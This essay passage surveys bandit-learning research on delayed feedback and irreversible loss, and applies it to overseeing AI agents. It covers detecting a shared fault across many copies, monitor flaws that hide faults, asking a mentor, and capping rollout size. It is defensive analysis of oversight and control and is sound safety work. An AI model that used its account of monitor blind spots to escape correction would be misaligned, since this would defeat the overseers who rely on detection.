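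Harm often surfaces later than success, so early results are biased toward success. To correct for this, Lancewicki and colleagues calculate two averages for each arm, one that counts every missing result as a success and one that counts it as a failure. They eliminate an arm only if its optimistic average is worse than another arm's pessimistic average, after allowing for chance. In one simulation, the best arm's successes and the other arms' failures all arrived 5,000 rounds late, and ordinary elimination permanently discarded the best arm.

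This caution means a longer wait. If two arms' success rates differ by 10 percentage points, the relevant delay is the time by which 97.5 percent of results have arrived. That is 37 days for exponential delays with a mean of 10 days, compared with a median of 7. For the uneven detector, it is 91 days, compared with a median of one.

Results that never arrive are even worse than late ones. Suppose two agents each have 40 percent recorded successes, 40 percent recorded failures and 20 percent missing results. If all the missing results are successes for one agent and failures for the other, their true success rates are 60 and 40 percent, and using them more will never reveal the difference.

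Overseers may also learn that harm has occurred without knowing which deployment caused it. In *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) study a player who sees only the total reward arriving in each round. They show that delay still adds to regret rather than multiplying it if the player knows the average delay. Their method uses one arm for a long stretch, so that most of the arriving rewards belong to it, and discards the results from a transition period between phases. With a dangerous system, long stretches increase the number of uses before anyone can tell that the system is at fault.

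### When a mistake is permanent

All of these guarantees assume that the learner can keep acting after a bad result. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) extends them to tasks with many linked decisions, but every episode begins from the same starting state, so no damage carries over from one episode to the next.

Standard methods can fail even when the damage fades. Tang, Ho and Liu (2020), in *Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions*, give the example of a bank whose repeated rejections make it harder for a group to repay future loans. They show that standard methods have linear regret in such cases, so the average loss per round never falls to zero. Their method avoids this by holding each choice long enough for its effects to settle, which works only because the influence of past choices wears off.

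Permanent loss is more serious. Suppose each use of an agent has an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss.

| Uses before any feedback | Chance of at least one irreversible loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

In an ordinary stochastic bandit, a feedback delay of 1,000 uses adds only a small, one-time amount to the total losses of a company that plans a million uses. But if a single loss would put the company out of business, the company will probably not survive the first 1,000 uses.

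Methods that protect a trusted baseline do not remove this risk. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes the "hidden debt" that builds up when a player repeats a harmful choice before its results arrive. Its method starts close to a trusted policy and experiments more only when the observed results favour experimenting by enough to allow for the missing results. The paper proves that the method's total loss exceeds the trusted policy's by a nearly constant amount, even with arbitrary delays. But the proof assumes that the loss in any one round has a fixed limit and that the trusted policy chooses every arm with some positive probability. If the trusted policy chose a dangerous arm 1 percent of the time, and that arm caused an irreversible loss in 10 percent of uses, the risk of irreversible loss would be 0.1 percent per round, as in the table.

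### Ten copies at once

Running many copies of a system also increases the number of uses before feedback. Suppose ten copies of an agent develop the same fault on the same day, and each independently passes its point of no return after a mean of 30 days, as in the base case. On average, the first of the ten passes it after 3 days. For the group, let W be the probability that overseers correct every copy before any of them passes its point of no return.

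If there is only one detection process, for example because overseers monitor a single copy, the mean detection time remains 10 days and W falls from 0.75 to 3/(3 + 10) = 0.231. If every copy can independently reveal the shared fault, the first detection takes one day on average. If overseers then correct all the copies together, W is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, the same as for one copy.

| Copies | One detection clock | Any copy can reveal the fault, all corrected together | As before, with a one-day response lag | Each copy detected and corrected separately |
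|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.231 | 0.750 | 0.537 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.750 | 0.027 | Below 0.001 |

More copies can speed up detection but not the response. A five-day lag lowers W to 0.635 for one copy and to 0.142 for ten, even if every copy can reveal the fault. An organisation that runs many copies therefore needs a way to stop them all at once. It should also check that the copies provide separate chances of detection, because if the same flaw in a monitor hides the fault in every copy, they provide only one chance between them.

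The comparison changes if losing one copy is tolerable. An average of 2.5 of the ten copies pass the point of no return before correction with one detection clock, compared with 0.32 with ten clocks and joint correction. If all ten copies share a single deadline with a mean of 30 days, such as the expiry of a common backup, the extra chances of detection raise W to 0.968.

### The survival bandit

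*The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) adds permanent loss to the bandit problem. The player starts with a budget that rises with each reward and falls with each loss, and play ends permanently if the budget reaches zero. One of the paper's examples is a medical trial that an ethics committee will end if patients do too badly.

Here the arm with the highest average reward may not be the safest one to start with. Suppose the purchasing company tries two trading agents with a budget of $3,000. Agent A gains $1,000 on 50 percent of trades and loses $1,000 on 30 percent. Agent B gains $1,000 on 10 percent and loses $1,000 on 2 percent. Both break even on the rest. A gains an average of $200 per trade and B gains $80, but the chance of ruin depends on how often an agent loses relative to how often it gains. Since the budget covers three losses, that chance is (0.3/0.5)³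 for A and (0.02/0.1)³ for B. The table gives the results over 10,000 trades.

| Policy | Chance of ruin | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always use A | 21.6% | $1.57 million |
| Always use B | 0.8% | $0.79 million |
| Use B until the budget reaches $20,000, then A | 0.8% | $1.96 million |

The best policy of the three protects the budget first and pursues the higher return once ruin has become unlikely. The company can plan this only because it knows the probabilities. Riou and colleagues study a player who has to learn them, and prove that no policy can keep regret small on every problem. For any policy, there are arms on which another policy would earn more, by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. They instead propose a policy that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that any policy that does better on some problems does worse on others. From the earliest rounds, it favours arms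 that look good, whereas an ordinary bandit method would use those rounds to explore.

This model assumes immediate feedback. If results arrive late, the company also has to reserve part of its budget for losses it has not yet seen. For example, if it has a budget of $60,000 and 50 outstanding trades that could each lose $1,000, it has to stop trading before its known losses reach $10,000 to be sure of avoiding ruin.

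Later work varies the player's aims and options. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) adds an adjustable weight on avoiding ruin. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) uses the same stopping rule to study how survival pressure affects rational agents. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider a setting where gains are limited, losses can be arbitrarily large, and the player can decline to act.

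### Asking before acting

An agent does not have to wait for feedback if someone tells it in advance what is safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. The agent's score in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall score is the product of these chances. Small risks add up over many rounds, so a low average risk is not enough, and the agent's total risk has to approach the mentor's.

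Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. Unless the agent keeps asking the mentor at a constant rate, there are problems on which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. To see why, suppose a million uses are spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation, and the agent asks about 1,000 of them. In the other 9,000, it has to guess which of two actions is safe, so it will guess wrong about 450,000 times. If wrong guesses carry an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000.

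They then show that the agent can succeed under further assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a class simple enough to learn, and the mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent follows its best guess at the mentor's policy but occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also always asks before taking an action that the mentor hasn't recommended in a similar situation. Over time, its total risk approaches the mentor's and the share of rounds in which it asks falls to zero.

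That can take a very long time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds after a million rounds suggest about 1 percentage point of extra risk and 100,000 questions to the mentor if one number describes each situation. If it takes ten numbers, they suggest about 52 percentage points and 720,000 questions. These are worst-case bounds, so an actual agent might do much better. The agent's measure of similarity must also reflect danger. Deleting files from a scratch copy of the code looks much like deleting them from the main copy, but the mentor's approval of one is weak evidence about the other.

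The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards when its actions permanently change the situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that it can. In their example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. No agent can learn which is which by trial and error without risking permanent failure. They prove that both the agent's average regret and its rate of asking for help fall to zero. They measure regret by comparing the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, whereas some earlier definitions would count an agent that chose wrongly as a success if it did as well as possible afterwards.

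In both models, the agent checks with the mentor before each uncertain action, and it can only be about as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no nearly safe mentor exists for it.

### How large a rollout can be

Without such a mentor, an organisation can still limit how much it uses a system before results arrive. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes a way to do this for software companies that release an update to a growing share of users. The company sets a budget for the total harm and a tolerance for the chance of exceeding it. It divides the tolerance among the stages, so an overall tolerance of 5 percent allows about 1 percent for each of five stages. At each stage, it releases the update to as many users as it can while keeping the chance of exceeding the remaining budget within that stage's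 tolerance. The calculation uses the outcomes of earlier stages, so if some of their harm had not yet surfaced, the next stage would be too large.

For irreversible losses, the limit should apply to all uses whose results are still outstanding. If each use has a probability p of causing such a loss and the organisation accepts a risk of ε before feedback, the largest number of outstanding uses is

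ln(1 − ε)/ln(1 − p), or roughly ε/p.

With p at 0.1 percent and ε at 5 percent, this is 51 uses. If results take 10 days, the organisation can allow about five uses a day across all copies, or one every two days for each of ten copies. If results take 30 days, it can allow fewer than two a day in total.

The number of outstanding results varies when delays vary. Joulani and colleagues show that with one use per round and an average delay of 100 rounds, the average number of results outstanding at any time is at most about 100. Over 10,000 rounds, their bound on the expected peak is about 180. An organisation with a strict limit should therefore count the outstanding results directly and pause when it reaches the limit.

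A better chance of correction allows a larger rollout. If each use has a 0.4 percent chance of starting a problem and overseers correct 75 percent of problems in time, p is 0.1 percent and the limit is 51 uses. If they correct 95 percent in time, p falls to 0.02 percent and the limit rises to 256. Overseers can also treat the problems they correct as warnings and stop the rollout before a loss. If the first sign of danger is the irreversible loss, releasing the system in smaller stages only postpones the risk, because the chance of a loss depends on the total number of uses.

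The organisation also has to estimate p. Suppose it has completed 3,000 uses, all the results are in, and none caused an irreversible loss. By the rule of three, p could still be as high as 0.1 percent, so a 5 percent tolerance allows only 51 more uses. A less pessimistic calculation, which treats every value of p as equally likely beforehand, allows about 157. Even 157 uses would add only about 5 percent to the total, so an organisation that wants to double its use of the system needs stronger evidence than a clean record, such as tests on isolated copies where no loss is permanent.
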